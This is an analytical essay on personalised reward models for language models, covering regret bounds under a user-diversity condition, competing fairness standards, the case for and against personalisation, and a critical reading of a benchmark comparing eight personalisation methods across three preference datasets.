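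Kang measures success by regret. The regret in one round is the value to the user of their best answer minus the value of the answer that the learned scores rank first. Bounded regret means that the total over all rounds stays below a fixed number however long the process runs, so large mistakes practically stop after some time.

The diversity condition concerns errors in the shared features. Let $g(x,y)$ be the difference between a wrong set of features and the true set, and let $\lambda_i$ be the weights of user $i$. The average squared effect of the error on users' scores is

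$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda_i \cdot g(x,y))^2\big]$$

over users, prompts and answers. Now consider every wrong model whose user weights are almost correct but whose top-ranked answers still cause regret. The condition is that the average effect stays above some positive number for all such models, even as "almost correct" becomes stricter and stricter. Put simply, an error in the features that leads to bad answers must also leave a visible mark on users' picks. The condition is certain to hold if users' weight vectors span every direction in the feature space.

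Diversity in this sense is different from a high rate of disagreement, which is what benchmarks usually measure. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. In one population, half the users have weights of (2, 0) and half have (−2, 0). They disagree about every pair of answers that differ in length, but their weights lie on a single line and provide no information about warmth. In another population, the weights are (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). If one answer is a point higher on both features, these users pick it with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, so they hardly disagree, but their weights span both directions. The 70/30 population resembles the first, since its users conflict along only one line. As Kang notes, demographic variety doesn't guarantee diversity in this sense either.

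When the condition holds, Kang proves that the greedy learner has bounded regret. For learning from a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each further tenfold reduction requires the same amount of additional data. When the condition fails, for every learner in a broad class there are some user preferences that fit the assumptions but lead to a total regret of at least a constant times $\log T$ after $T$ rounds. This lower bound grows slowly, doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

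The proofs assume a finite set of users, rewards that are exactly linear in the shared features, and a single best answer for each user and prompt that scores higher than all others by a fixed margin. The margin is hard to reconcile with free text, where changing one word usually produces an answer with nearly the same reward. Kang replies that a model can treat imperceptibly different answers as the same one.

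A more serious problem is that the theorem about failure covers only populations where the condition does not hold, and there may be none. In the population with weights of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the learner never learns about warmth, but no user there cares about warmth, so no user gets a worse answer. This seems to be true in general, because an error that leaves all scores unchanged also leaves all top-ranked answers unchanged, and the fixed margin makes very small changes in the scores harmless too. Kang also assumes that the set of possible models is compact, which excludes an endless series of harmful errors with ever fainter effects. Under these assumptions, the condition appears to hold for every population. Kang's own result for fixed datasets supports this, since it assumes compactness and the margin but not diversity.

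Diversity can still affect how long learning takes, because the upper bound on total regret becomes very large when harmful errors are hard to detect in the observed choices. It also matters for newcomers, who are outside Kang's fixed set of users and may have tastes that the shared features can't express.

In Kang's simulations, a population of ten users with ten shared features met the condition and made 400,000 picks in total. Total regret levelled off as predicted, but even in the quickest of three runs the last mistake came in round 102,781, after about 10,000 picks per user. By comparison, LoRe had about four pairs per person in PRISM.

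## What fairness between users could mean

Whether a reward model is fair to its users depends on the standard of fairness, and the common standards conflict. Suppose a developer must choose between three reward models for a chatbot whose users are 85% majority and 15% minority. The table gives the share of each group's choices that each model predicts correctly. All the numbers are invented.

| | Majority users | Minority users | Average over all users | Gap between groups |
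|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 50% | 84.0% | 40 points |
| Model 2 | 80% | 75% | 79.3% | 5 points |
| Model 3 | 91% | 60% | 86.4% | 31 points |

Each choice is between two answers, so for minority users model 1 does no better than a coin toss.

### Four standards for the same models

Model 3 has the highest average accuracy, and model 2 has the smallest gap. Model 2 also has the highest accuracy for its worst-served group, 75%, so it is the best model by the max-min standard. A change is a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, so this standard depends on which model the developer uses now. If the developer uses model 1, switching to model 3 is a Pareto improvement because both groups gain, but switching to model 2 isn't, because majority users lose 10 points.

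If every wrong prediction does equal harm, utilitarians would choose the highest average, because they want the largest total well-being, whoever receives it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) set out the usual argument for this view, from the economist John Harsanyi, though they reject it as a general basis for AI. The argument assumes that every person and the AI system follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Harsanyi proved that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. He also argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be would give everyone the same weight. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) relies on this reasoning to define the ideal shared reward model as one that adds up users' utilities.

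Weighting all users equally gives a small group little influence. With the accuracies in the table, model 2 would then beat model 3 on average only if minority users made up more than 42% of the population. But if the developer averages over the two groups instead of over users, models 1, 2 and 3 score 70%, 77.5% and 75.5%, so model 2 is best. A paper could report either result as "average accuracy".

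The smallest gap appeals to strict egalitarians, who value equality in itself. But a developer can close a gap without helping anyone. If the developer replaced one in six of model 2's predictions for the majority with a coin toss, accuracy for that group would fall to 75% and the gap would disappear. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many fairness methods do it. They compare it to making access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. They accept that equality can have valuable effects, such as preventing stigma, but find that machine learning researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify levelling down on those grounds. A large gap is still useful because it shows where to look for a problem.

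Max-min resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, permits inequalities that make the least advantaged better off than they would be under strict equality. Max-min neither rewards nor penalises levelling down. The coin-tossing version of model 2 ties with the original because the worst result is 75% in both. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the next-worst group. Max-min also ignores group sizes. Even if the minority were only 1% of users, it would still favour lowering the majority's result by 11 points to raise the minority's by 15.

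Rawls's principle may not apply to chatbots, because he wrote about the main institutions of society. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI falls under egalitarian norms when it becomes part of those institutions, and that developers must then give particular attention to the worst-off. His argument could cover a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits, but is unlikely to cover one that explains heat pumps. Also, the users a reward model serves worst may not be badly off in other ways, since a minority user could be a wealthy person with unusual tastes in prose.

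Some positions fall between the average and max-min. *Prioritarians* give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off. In the example, each minority user would have to count as much as 4.2 majority users before model 2 overtook model 3. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula, which sorts the results from worst to best and adds them up with adjustable weights. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum level for every group. With a minimum of 60%, models 2 and 3 both qualify and model 3 has the better average, but with a minimum of 70%, only model 2 qualifies. Most of the moral disagreement is then about where to set the minimum.

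Pareto improvement is the least controversial standard, because nobody is made worse off for someone else's benefit, and *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) designs a training method around it. But it often can't settle a choice between models, such as models 2 and 3. It also rules out switching from model 2 to either of the others, so it protects a developer's current arrangement, however that came about. Group averages can also hide losses. The majority's rise from 90% to 91% could mean that half of its members gained 6 points and the other half lost 4.

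### Fairness in the process

All four standards apply only to results, whereas procedural fairness concerns how the developer reaches them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as preserving each group's distinct preferences during reward model training, a test that pooled training fails however accurate the model is.

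Applying the definition strictly can mean choosing a model that is worse for both groups. Suppose model 1 contains a separate scorer for each group, and the minority's scorer has learned nothing from its few preference pairs. Model 3 is a shared scorer, which does better for the minority because the two groups agree about many answers. Only model 1 preserves both sets of preferences, yet both groups would be better off with model 3. Gopinadh and colleagues test their own method by comparing accuracy between groups, which measures results.

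Another version of procedural fairness requires equal influence, as in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026). Pooled training arguably satisfies it already, provided every user supplies the same number of choices. But minorities can have equal influence and still regularly lose, as they do in fair votes. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that a procedure should respect claims in proportion to their strength, and proposes some randomness. If all users' claims are equally strong and 85% of users prefer one answer, a shared chatbot could give that answer 85% of the time and the minority's answer 15% of the time. Only 74.5% of replies would then suit their reader, compared with 85% if everybody always got the majority's answer.

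Votes and lotteries make sense when one decision applies to everybody. The length of Ana's replies doesn't affect Ben, so they don't need to vote on it. This is probably the simplest argument for personalisation, and it holds only as long as Ana's replies affect nobody else.

### The case for personalisation

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) lists the advantages and dangers of adapting language models to individuals. It covers adaptation through prompts and memories as well as through reward models.

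One benefit of personalisation is autonomy. Users who control how a chatbot behaves may come to see it as their own, and they can use it without accepting the developer's values. A personalised model also need not treat one culture as the standard. Kirk and colleagues mention an earlier model that gave priority to Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

Fairness could also mean better service for people whom pooled training ignores, including non-native speakers, speakers of dialects and people with disabilities that affect communication. Gârbacea (2026) adds in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once, and then gets responses that fit poorly on all three. If 70% of users share the majority's taste on each of these dimensions, and the dimensions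 are independent, only 34% share it on all three, so most users would be in the minority on at least one.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because it helps minority users without making the majority worse off. This is plausible for users who have supplied plenty of data but less so for those who have made only a few choices, so whether everybody gains needs to be measured. The claim also leaves out effects on people other than the user.

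The last argument concerns power. Kirk and colleagues write of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers have often relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines written by a few researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that pooling labels from unrepresentative contractors amounts to a hidden rule for combining preferences, and that the result is not what society prefers. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that alignment helps powerful institutions entrench their own view of the world.

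Personalisation removes only part of this power. The developer still trains the underlying language model and decides which answers users compare. The people who supplied the original data still shape the parts of the scorer that all users share.

### The case against

Kirk and colleagues worry that people with personalised chatbots will mostly read what they already believe and overestimate how many others agree. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) adds that personalisation may make the chatbot easier to sway, so that user and model confirm each other's opinions. Gârbacea accepts the danger but replies that shared models have the opposite fault. In one experiment Gârbacea cites, heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This is evidence that current chatbots flatten opinion, though it doesn't show that pooled preferences are the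 cause.

Some rare preferences are hateful, which is a harder problem for anyone who defends personalisation as fairness to minorities. A reward model that learns from a racist user's choices will give racist replies high scores, and by the accuracy standard it will be serving a minority user well.

With personalisation, some users also give up more privacy or do more work than others. A personalised reward model needs a record of each user's choices, and Gârbacea notes that even harmless-looking preferences about style and content can reveal a person's politics, health or sexual orientation. A rare combination of tastes is also more likely to identify someone. Kirk and colleagues describe feedback as unpaid work for the company and point out that marginalised communities may have to do more of it because the default suits them least. Majority users get good answers without rating anything.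 People who can't afford a personalised service may get none of the benefits.

People rely most on tools that suit them, so dependence is closely tied to usefulness. The better a chatbot fits its users, the more easily they trust it when it is wrong, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to encourage this. Gârbacea answers the related fear of manipulation by arguing that imposing the majority's preferences on everybody is manipulation too. This stretches the meaning of manipulation, because a shared model can impose average preferences on people but can't be tailored to exploit a person's weaknesses without information about that person.

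### Limits, and who sets them

Kirk and colleagues conclude that personalisation should be allowed within bounds, which they arrange in three layers. The law rules out some adaptations, such as a model that produces child abuse material or incites genocide. Within the law, each developer adds limits based on its ethics, its community's norms or its commercial interests. One company might allow a far-right or far-left chatbot, while another permits only centrist positions. Within both sets of limits, users decide everything else, including reading level, style and what the chatbot remembers.

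Gârbacea sets limits on personalisation according to its effects instead of according to authority. Users may freely adapt tone, length, format and level of expertise, because these choices mainly affect the users themselves. Personalisation needs safeguards when it involves value-laden topics or vulnerable users. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others must be the same for everyone. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) divides personal data in a similar way, with stronger consent and deletion rights for inferences about health, religion, politics or emotional state.

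The border between style and substance is less clear than these lists suggest. Gârbacea's example of a harmless difference is that 60% of annotators might prefer direct answers and 40% careful caveats. But in an answer about drug interactions, the caveats are safety-critical. A preference pair also doesn't record why somebody chose an answer. If Ana picks a short reply that omits a warning, the reward model may learn that she likes brevity, that she dislikes warnings, or both.

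Limiting a model's answers is therefore easier than limiting the preferences its reward model learns. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a shared safety model could discard unacceptable candidates before Ana's personal scorer ranks the rest. Her scorer may still have learned to give warnings low scores, but it can't select an answer the safety model has removed.

One objection is that such limits bring back the majority's judgement. If pooled annotators shouldn't decide what a good answer is, it is odd to let them decide what a harmful one is. People disagree about harm too. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful various prompts are and found that personalised predictions of these ratings were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. All the raters lived in the United States, and a worldwide sample might well disagree more. Using the law to set the limits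 doesn't avoid the problem. Some countries ban favourable writing about homosexuality, and a chatbot that follows such a law enforces the majority's view against users whom personalisation should help.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) would base the fixed rules on human rights and established law and seek legitimacy for them through broad democratic processes. This helps, but democratic processes have majorities too, so minorities have to rely mainly on the rights for protection. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that public participation takes work and depends on institutions that some communities lack, so it could deepen existing inequalities.

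The objection is strongest against the developers' own layer, where a company may forbid an unpopular opinion because it is bad for business. It is weaker against rules that protect other people. A reply that helps a user harass a neighbour affects someone who never chose that user's settings. Somebody has to make a common decision in such cases, and deciding to set no limit favours the harasser.

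### Adapting to individuals or to groups

Group models need less data from each user than individual ones. Their results are also easier to audit, because an outsider can check whether a chatbot serves speakers of a dialect badly, whereas one person's bad experience may be chance. Some norms belong to groups rather than individuals. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and doctors accurate diagnosis. Simply merging their preferences would hide this difference.

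A group model risks treating people as typical members of their group. Suppose 80% of the ethnic majority in some country prefer short replies, while 60% of an ethnic minority prefer long ones. A shared scorer favours short replies and satisfies 40% of the minority. A separate scorer for each ethnic group raises this to 60% and changes nothing for the majority, so by group averages it is a Pareto improvement. But the 40% of the minority who prefer short replies now get long ones because of their ethnicity.

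Kirk and colleagues call this problem essentialism and profiling: the system places people in categories without their consent and treats a fluid identity as fixed. Demographic information may not even help much. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gave language models participants' countries and demographic details and compared the models' answers with the participants' own. The extra information brought some models closer to people's answers but made others worse or left them unchanged.

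Grouping users by similar choices avoids demographic stereotypes, although users still don't choose their group. Fully individual adaptation avoids groups in the long run, but it needs a starting point for users who have made no choices yet. The common vector that P-RLHF gives these newcomers isn't neutral, because it reflects the pool, which the majority dominates. One compromise is to let newcomers pick a starting group, or none, and to let their own choices quickly outweigh it.

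### Predicting choices and serving interests

Every accuracy figure in the table measures how well a model predicts what people pick. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) treats this as only one of several possible goals. He distinguishes revealed preferences, which show in people's behaviour, from the ideal preferences people would have if they were informed and rational, and he distinguishes both from interests and values. Kirk and colleagues also say that a personalised model may not produce results its user would endorse on reflection.

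People can choose against their own interests because they lack information. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to buy a heat pump and prefers a short reply that leaves out the running costs. With a perfect model of her choices, she would keep getting such replies. People can also choose against their interests because they have adapted to poor conditions, as the economist Amartya Sen has argued. Someone used to chatbots that misunderstand their dialect may learn to prefer very simple replies, and training a model on those choices would make the poor service permanent.

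Personalised training may even widen the gap between what users choose and what is in their interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators in ordinary RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their choices approximate a standard of good assistance. Users who click on the reply they like are instead expressing a personal preference. A personalised reward model trained on those clicks can predict them more accurately and still be a worse measure of how good an answer is.

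People may not notice when personalisation works against them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser moved participants' decisions further towards its recommendation by tailoring its case to their personal circumstances, without adding any new evidence. Participants noticed the tailoring but didn't rate the adviser as more trustworthy or competent. Personalisation can also help users. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), a personalised assistant improved the quality and creativity of people's work, although the interactions were brief.

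Users' interests also change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks whether a personalised adviser should keep to the values a user started with or follow each new version of the user. A reward model trained once on old choices keeps to the starting values, while one retrained every week follows the changes. Neither approach distinguishes a change of mind from a moment of weakness. Lang proposes an adviser that reasons with the user and raises conflicts between what they say they value and what they do. If someone hoped to give up meat but kept choosing meat recipes, this adviser would ask them about it, whereas a model trained only on their choices would keep suggesting meat recipes.

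Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep a common standard of good assistance and treat each user's preferences as information that the assistant needs. But someone has to write that standard, and a developer who overrides people's choices for their own good can easily impose the majority's idea of a good life. Ana's choices are probably the best available evidence of her interests when it comes to the length of a reply. They are much weaker evidence when it comes to advice about money or medicine, and a reward model's accuracy in predicting her choices doesn't measure how well they reflect her interests.

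## Benchmarks that vary how much users disagree

Most comparisons of personalised reward models rely on accuracy, which is easy to compute but is an imperfect measure of how well a model serves someone. These comparisons were long hard to combine because researchers tested each new method on different data. Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three datasets (*Findings of EMNLP*, November 2025). Users disagree much more in some of the datasets than in others, so the researchers could also test whether disagreement determines how much personalisation helps.

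Two of the eight methods ignore the user. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is a shared reward model. The other six are individual reward models, P-RLHF, VPL, GPO, the baseline that puts a user number in the prompt, and the method that retrieves three of a user's past pairs as examples for a language model. Nearly everything runs on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, a small model from 2023.

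### Three datasets and their users

P-SOUPS simulates users by giving GPT-4 instructions about which answers to prefer. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines six instructions in three opposed pairs. The first pair contrasts answers an elementary school student could follow with answers only a PhD student in the field could follow, the second concise answers with exhaustive ones, and the third friendly and funny answers with unfriendly ones. A language model wrote answers to 10,000 prompts to fit these preferences, and GPT-4 chose between them by applying one instruction at a time. Dong and colleagues describe the dataset in terms of the eight possible personas formed by taking one instruction from each pair, but their statistics list six users, presumably one per instruction.

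Reddit TL;DR is the only one of the three with human judges. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The labellers went through paid training, and the researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The instructions ranked the criteria, with capturing the essence of the post at the top and matching its style at the bottom. These steps make sense for training a shared reward model, but they remove much of the variety in taste that a personalised one could learn. Dong and colleagues used the five labellers with the most judgements, as *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* had done.

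*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated users from reward models. The researchers collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. They wanted answers that were all good, so that choosing between them would be a matter of taste. Ten publicly available reward models scored every answer. Each simulated user is a weighted mix of these reward models and always picks the answer with the higher score. Dong and colleagues used eight reward models as users.

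### Measures of disagreement

For each dataset, Dong and colleagues calculated how many preference pairs users disagreed on at all, and how many they disagreed on strongly, meaning that at least 30% of users went against the majority. They also counted how often each user agreed with the majority across all pairs.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | GPT-4 | Hired labellers | Reward models |
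| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Recorded picks | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Pairs where anyone dissents | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The 179,000 picks for TL;DR probably cover all labellers, since Dong and colleagues never train on more than 35,000. Stiennon and colleagues usually had only one person judge each pair, so the disagreement figures must come from the minority of pairs that several people judged, such as the shared pool used to check labellers against each other.

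A user who agrees with the majority vote less than 50% of the time counts as a minority user. Dong and colleagues call 50% random performance, but each user's own vote counts towards the majority, so random choices produce agreement above 50%. If five users all picked at random, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time. The figure is 66% for six users and 64% for eight, if a coin toss settles ties. The 50% rule therefore finds only people who tend to oppose the majority. Someone whose tastes are unrelated to the majority's would usually count as a majority user.

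The same calculation helps to explain the low agreement figures in P-SOUPS, which Dong and colleagues say could reflect either conflict or noise. Six users picking at random would agree with the majority more often than the six P-SOUPS users do, so the cause is mostly conflict. If the six were three pairs of perfect opposites, they would split three against three every time, and the majority vote would be random. No P-SOUPS user counts as a minority user, although a shared scorer can serve hardly any of them.

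Dong and colleagues treat only one user as a minority, user 8 of PersonalLLM, who agrees with the majority on 33% of pairs.

### Room for personalisation

A personalised model can learn only the consistent part of a user's behaviour, so disagreement between users doesn't by itself make personalisation useful. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared reward model's accuracy and the highest accuracy that the user's own consistency allows. Suppose a shared model correctly predicts 70% of Ana's picks, and she departs from her usual preference 10% of the time. No model can predict more than 90% of her picks, so the room is 20 percentage points. If the shared model predicted 85%, the room would be 5 points.

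The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM always choose consistently, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%. For TL;DR the ceiling is unknown, because measuring it requires asking the same person about the same pair twice. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, based on the reliability psychologists expect of survey answers. This is a loose analogy, since survey reliability is a different statistic from the share of picks a model can predict. Even the rate at which people repeat their picks would slightly understate the ceiling, because someone who chooses their preferred answer 95% of the time gives the same answer twice only about 90% of the time.

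### Accuracy by method

The table shows the average accuracy over users with the largest training sets: 50,000 samples for P-SOUPS, 100,000 for PersonalLLM and 35,000 for TL;DR.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User number in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Retrieved examples | 48% | 51% | 49% |
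| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Individual reward models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| P-RLHF | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The shared model does no better than guessing on P-SOUPS, as expected when every vote is close to a tie. P-RLHF beats it by 37 points and beats the user-number baseline by 36. Dong and colleagues report the 36-point gap as the largest difference between methods. They also report that P-RLHF is up to 6 points more accurate than individual models. The lead is 6 points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR and 2 points on PersonalLLM.

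On P-SOUPS, P-RLHF overtakes individual models only when there is enough training data. With 1,000 samples, individual models reach 74% and P-RLHF reaches 55%. With 10,000 samples, P-RLHF leads by 83% to 79%. These sizes appear to count all users together, because P-SOUPS has only 53,000 samples in total, so 1,000 samples is about 170 per user. The result is the reverse of the usual argument for sharing, which is that it helps most when each person has supplied little data. A likely reason is that these users have opposite preferences, so P-RLHF has to learn to tell them apart before the shared network is useful. On PersonalLLM, where most users have more in common, the two methods tie at 1,000 samples.

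On TL;DR, only P-RLHF does better than the existing reward model, which was not trained on these labellers. Individual models are 2 points worse than the shared one, which suggests that having less data per model hurt accuracy more than fitting each labeller helped. But Dong and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so differences this small may be chance. If a test used 1,000 pairs, for example, sampling alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points.

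The ranking of the other methods varies by dataset. GPO is third on PersonalLLM but close to chance on P-SOUPS, where extra data didn't help it. This fits the advice in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that no personalisation technique is best and that the choice depends partly on the available data. The retrieval method scored 48 to 51%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the small language model, which probably couldn't infer a user's preferences from three examples. A current model might do much better, so this result is the least informative about current practice.

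### User 8

Dong and colleagues also published separate results for each PersonalLLM user.

| User | Shared | Individual | P-RLHF | GPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 87% | 90% | 83% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 83% | 46% |
| 3 | 82% | 77% | 85% | 76% |
| 4 | 78% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| 5 | 86% | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| 6 | 73% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| 7 | 58% | 73% | 88% | 49% |
| 8 | 35% | 71% | 57% | 81% |

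All three personalised methods improve accuracy for user 8, but by very different amounts. P-RLHF has the best average in this table but the second-worst result for user 8. Its 57% accuracy for that user is below the 65% that the shared model, which is right 35% of the time, would reach if its predictions were reversed. P-RLHF can in principle represent opposed preferences, as the experiment with long and short summaries showed. But here seven of the eight users shaped the shared network in roughly the same direction, and half of the usual training loss does not depend on who the user is. Either could have lowered P-RLHF's accuracy for user 8.

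The fairest method differs between the standards of fairness discussed earlier. P-RLHF is a Pareto improvement over the shared model, because no user loses and all but user 5 gain. Individual models are not, because user 2 loses 2 points and user 3 loses 5. But the worst-served user gets 71% with individual models and 57% with P-RLHF, so max-min favours individual models. GPO serves user 8 best of all but falls below chance for users 2 and 7, neither of whom counts as a minority user. Its average over the eight users is 72%, the same as the shared model's.

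The table omits VPL because its results match the shared model's for all eight users, to the percentage point. A method that treated users differently would be very unlikely to match the shared model this closely by chance, so VPL had most likely stopped using its user vector, a failure known as posterior collapse.

The shared model predicts User 7's choices only slightly better than chance, and P-RLHF improves accuracy by 30 points, its largest gain for any user. But an audit limited to minority users under Dong and colleagues' 50% rule would exclude User 7.

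The individual models in the table average 81%, which matches the runs with 10,000 samples, while the runs with 100,000 reached 86%. The per-user results therefore probably come from the smaller training set. User 8 might do better with more data, but Dong and colleagues don't report that result.

Dong and colleagues also do not say which reward model user 8 is, so it is unclear what kind of preference this user has. One of the ten reward models that Zollo and colleagues list is a "cost" model from a safety project, and such models normally give high scores to harmful answers. If its scores were not reversed, they would tend to run opposite to those of the other models. If user 8 is this cost model, the study's main evidence for protecting minority viewpoints concerns a simulated user who prefers harmful answers.

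### New users

Dong and colleagues tested GPO on PersonalLLM against the two stopgaps described earlier, using newcomers with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. They left out P-RLHF because it would need retraining. GPO's accuracy was 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, the same as that of individual models trained on the full data. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user gave 73 to 75%, and the shared model gave 74% with no data from the newcomer. Training the shared model a little further on the newcomer's pairs lowered its accuracy slightly, to 71–73%.

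This result is strong for GPO but somewhat puzzling, because the same method averaged only 81% on the users it was trained on, even with the largest training set. The new users may have been easier to predict. PersonalLLM creates additional users by mixing the same reward models in new proportions. If the new users were made this way, GPO had already learned from the reward models behind their preferences and only had to infer the proportions from 30 pairs. That would be easier than predicting a real new user, who can have preferences that no earlier user shares.

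### The personalisation tax

A reward model fitted to one person's choices may lose abilities it had before. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took an existing reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning and trained it further on users' choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and measured the share of pairs in which the model rated that answer higher.

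| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Individual models, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Shared model, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual models, PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Shared model, PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Individual models, TL;DR | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Shared model, TL;DR | 87% | 83% | 95% |

The paper reports declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning and attributes them to personalisation. However, the individual models declined by 20 points only in ordinary chat, on P-SOUPS. Their safety score fell by at most 10 points and their reasoning score by at most 7. The shared model lost 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning on P-SOUPS, and it also did worse than the individual models on PersonalLLM and TL;DR.

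Personalisation reduced the damage compared with a shared model trained on the same users' picks, which is the comparison a developer who trains on such picks has to make, so the name "personalisation tax" is misleading. Most of the loss seems to come from training on this kind of data, whether or not the model is personalised. P-SOUPS rewards unfriendly answers for one user and friendly ones for another, and a shared model trained on these contradictory preferences may lose existing abilities without learning anything new.

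Individual models still lowered these scores, and the real loss could be larger than measured. In this experiment they predicted only 66% of picks on P-SOUPS, compared with 80% in the main results, so a closer fit to the users might have lowered the scores further. Averages can also hide one user whose model became much less safe than the rest. The published scores cover only the shared, individual and user-number models, so the loss for P-RLHF, VPL and GPO is unknown.

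Later work looks for similar losses in the output of personalised language models. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that scores factual accuracy and personalisation together. Their own correction method made the answers substantially more accurate while keeping them personalised.

### Does disagreement predict the gain?

Dong and colleagues conclude that the properties of a dataset predict how much personalisation helps. The comparison between P-SOUPS and TL;DR supports this, since users in P-SOUPS disagree about everything and gain the most from personalisation. PersonalLLM makes the claim harder to assess. Only 16% of its pairs are strongly contested, compared with 27% in TL;DR, but P-RLHF beats the shared model by 14 points on PersonalLLM and by only 4 on TL;DR.

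The table compares several possible measures with the gain, using an assumed ceiling of 90% for TL;DR. The third and fifth rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming that every user judged every pair. They show ranges where those figures allow more than one answer.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where anyone dissents | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
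| How often two random users disagree | 56–60% | 26–40% | 25% |
| Room above the trained shared model | 51 points | 26 points | 26 points |
| Room above the majority vote | 41–49 points | 15–26 points | 5 points |
| Gain from P-RLHF over the shared model | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The 30% threshold fails because it misses lone dissenters. One person in a group of eight is 12.5%, so a pair counts as strongly contested only if at least three people dissent. User 8 could disagree with the other seven on every pair without raising this measure. Yet users like this have the most to gain. Users 6, 7 and 8 account for 78% of P-RLHF's total gain across the eight PersonalLLM users.

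The share of pairs on which anyone dissents puts the datasets in the right order, but it rises with the number of users, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees. A single contrarian can also push it close to 100%. The rate at which two random users disagree avoids both problems, but it barely separates PersonalLLM from TL;DR if the true value for PersonalLLM is near the bottom of its range.

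Measured from the accuracy of a trained shared model, the room for personalisation is 26 points on both PersonalLLM and TL;DR. But this figure includes the shared model's ordinary mistakes as well as its inability to satisfy users who disagree. On TL;DR, the majority vote matches about 85% of users' picks, while the shared model predicts 64%. Most of the gap therefore comes from failing to predict what the labellers agree on, which a user vector does not fix. Measuring from the majority vote instead excludes these mistakes, and the remaining room tracks the gains from personalisation quite closely.

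Even this version treats every dissent as a difference in taste, up to the assumed ceiling, and TL;DR may contain hardly any such differences. Suppose all five labellers had identical tastes, but they chose at random on 42% of pairs because the summaries were so close, and each picked the better summary 96.5% of the time on the rest. At least one labeller would then dissent on 49% of pairs, and at least two on 27%, as in the real data. No model could predict more than about 77% of these labellers' picks, and a shared model could match a personalised one.

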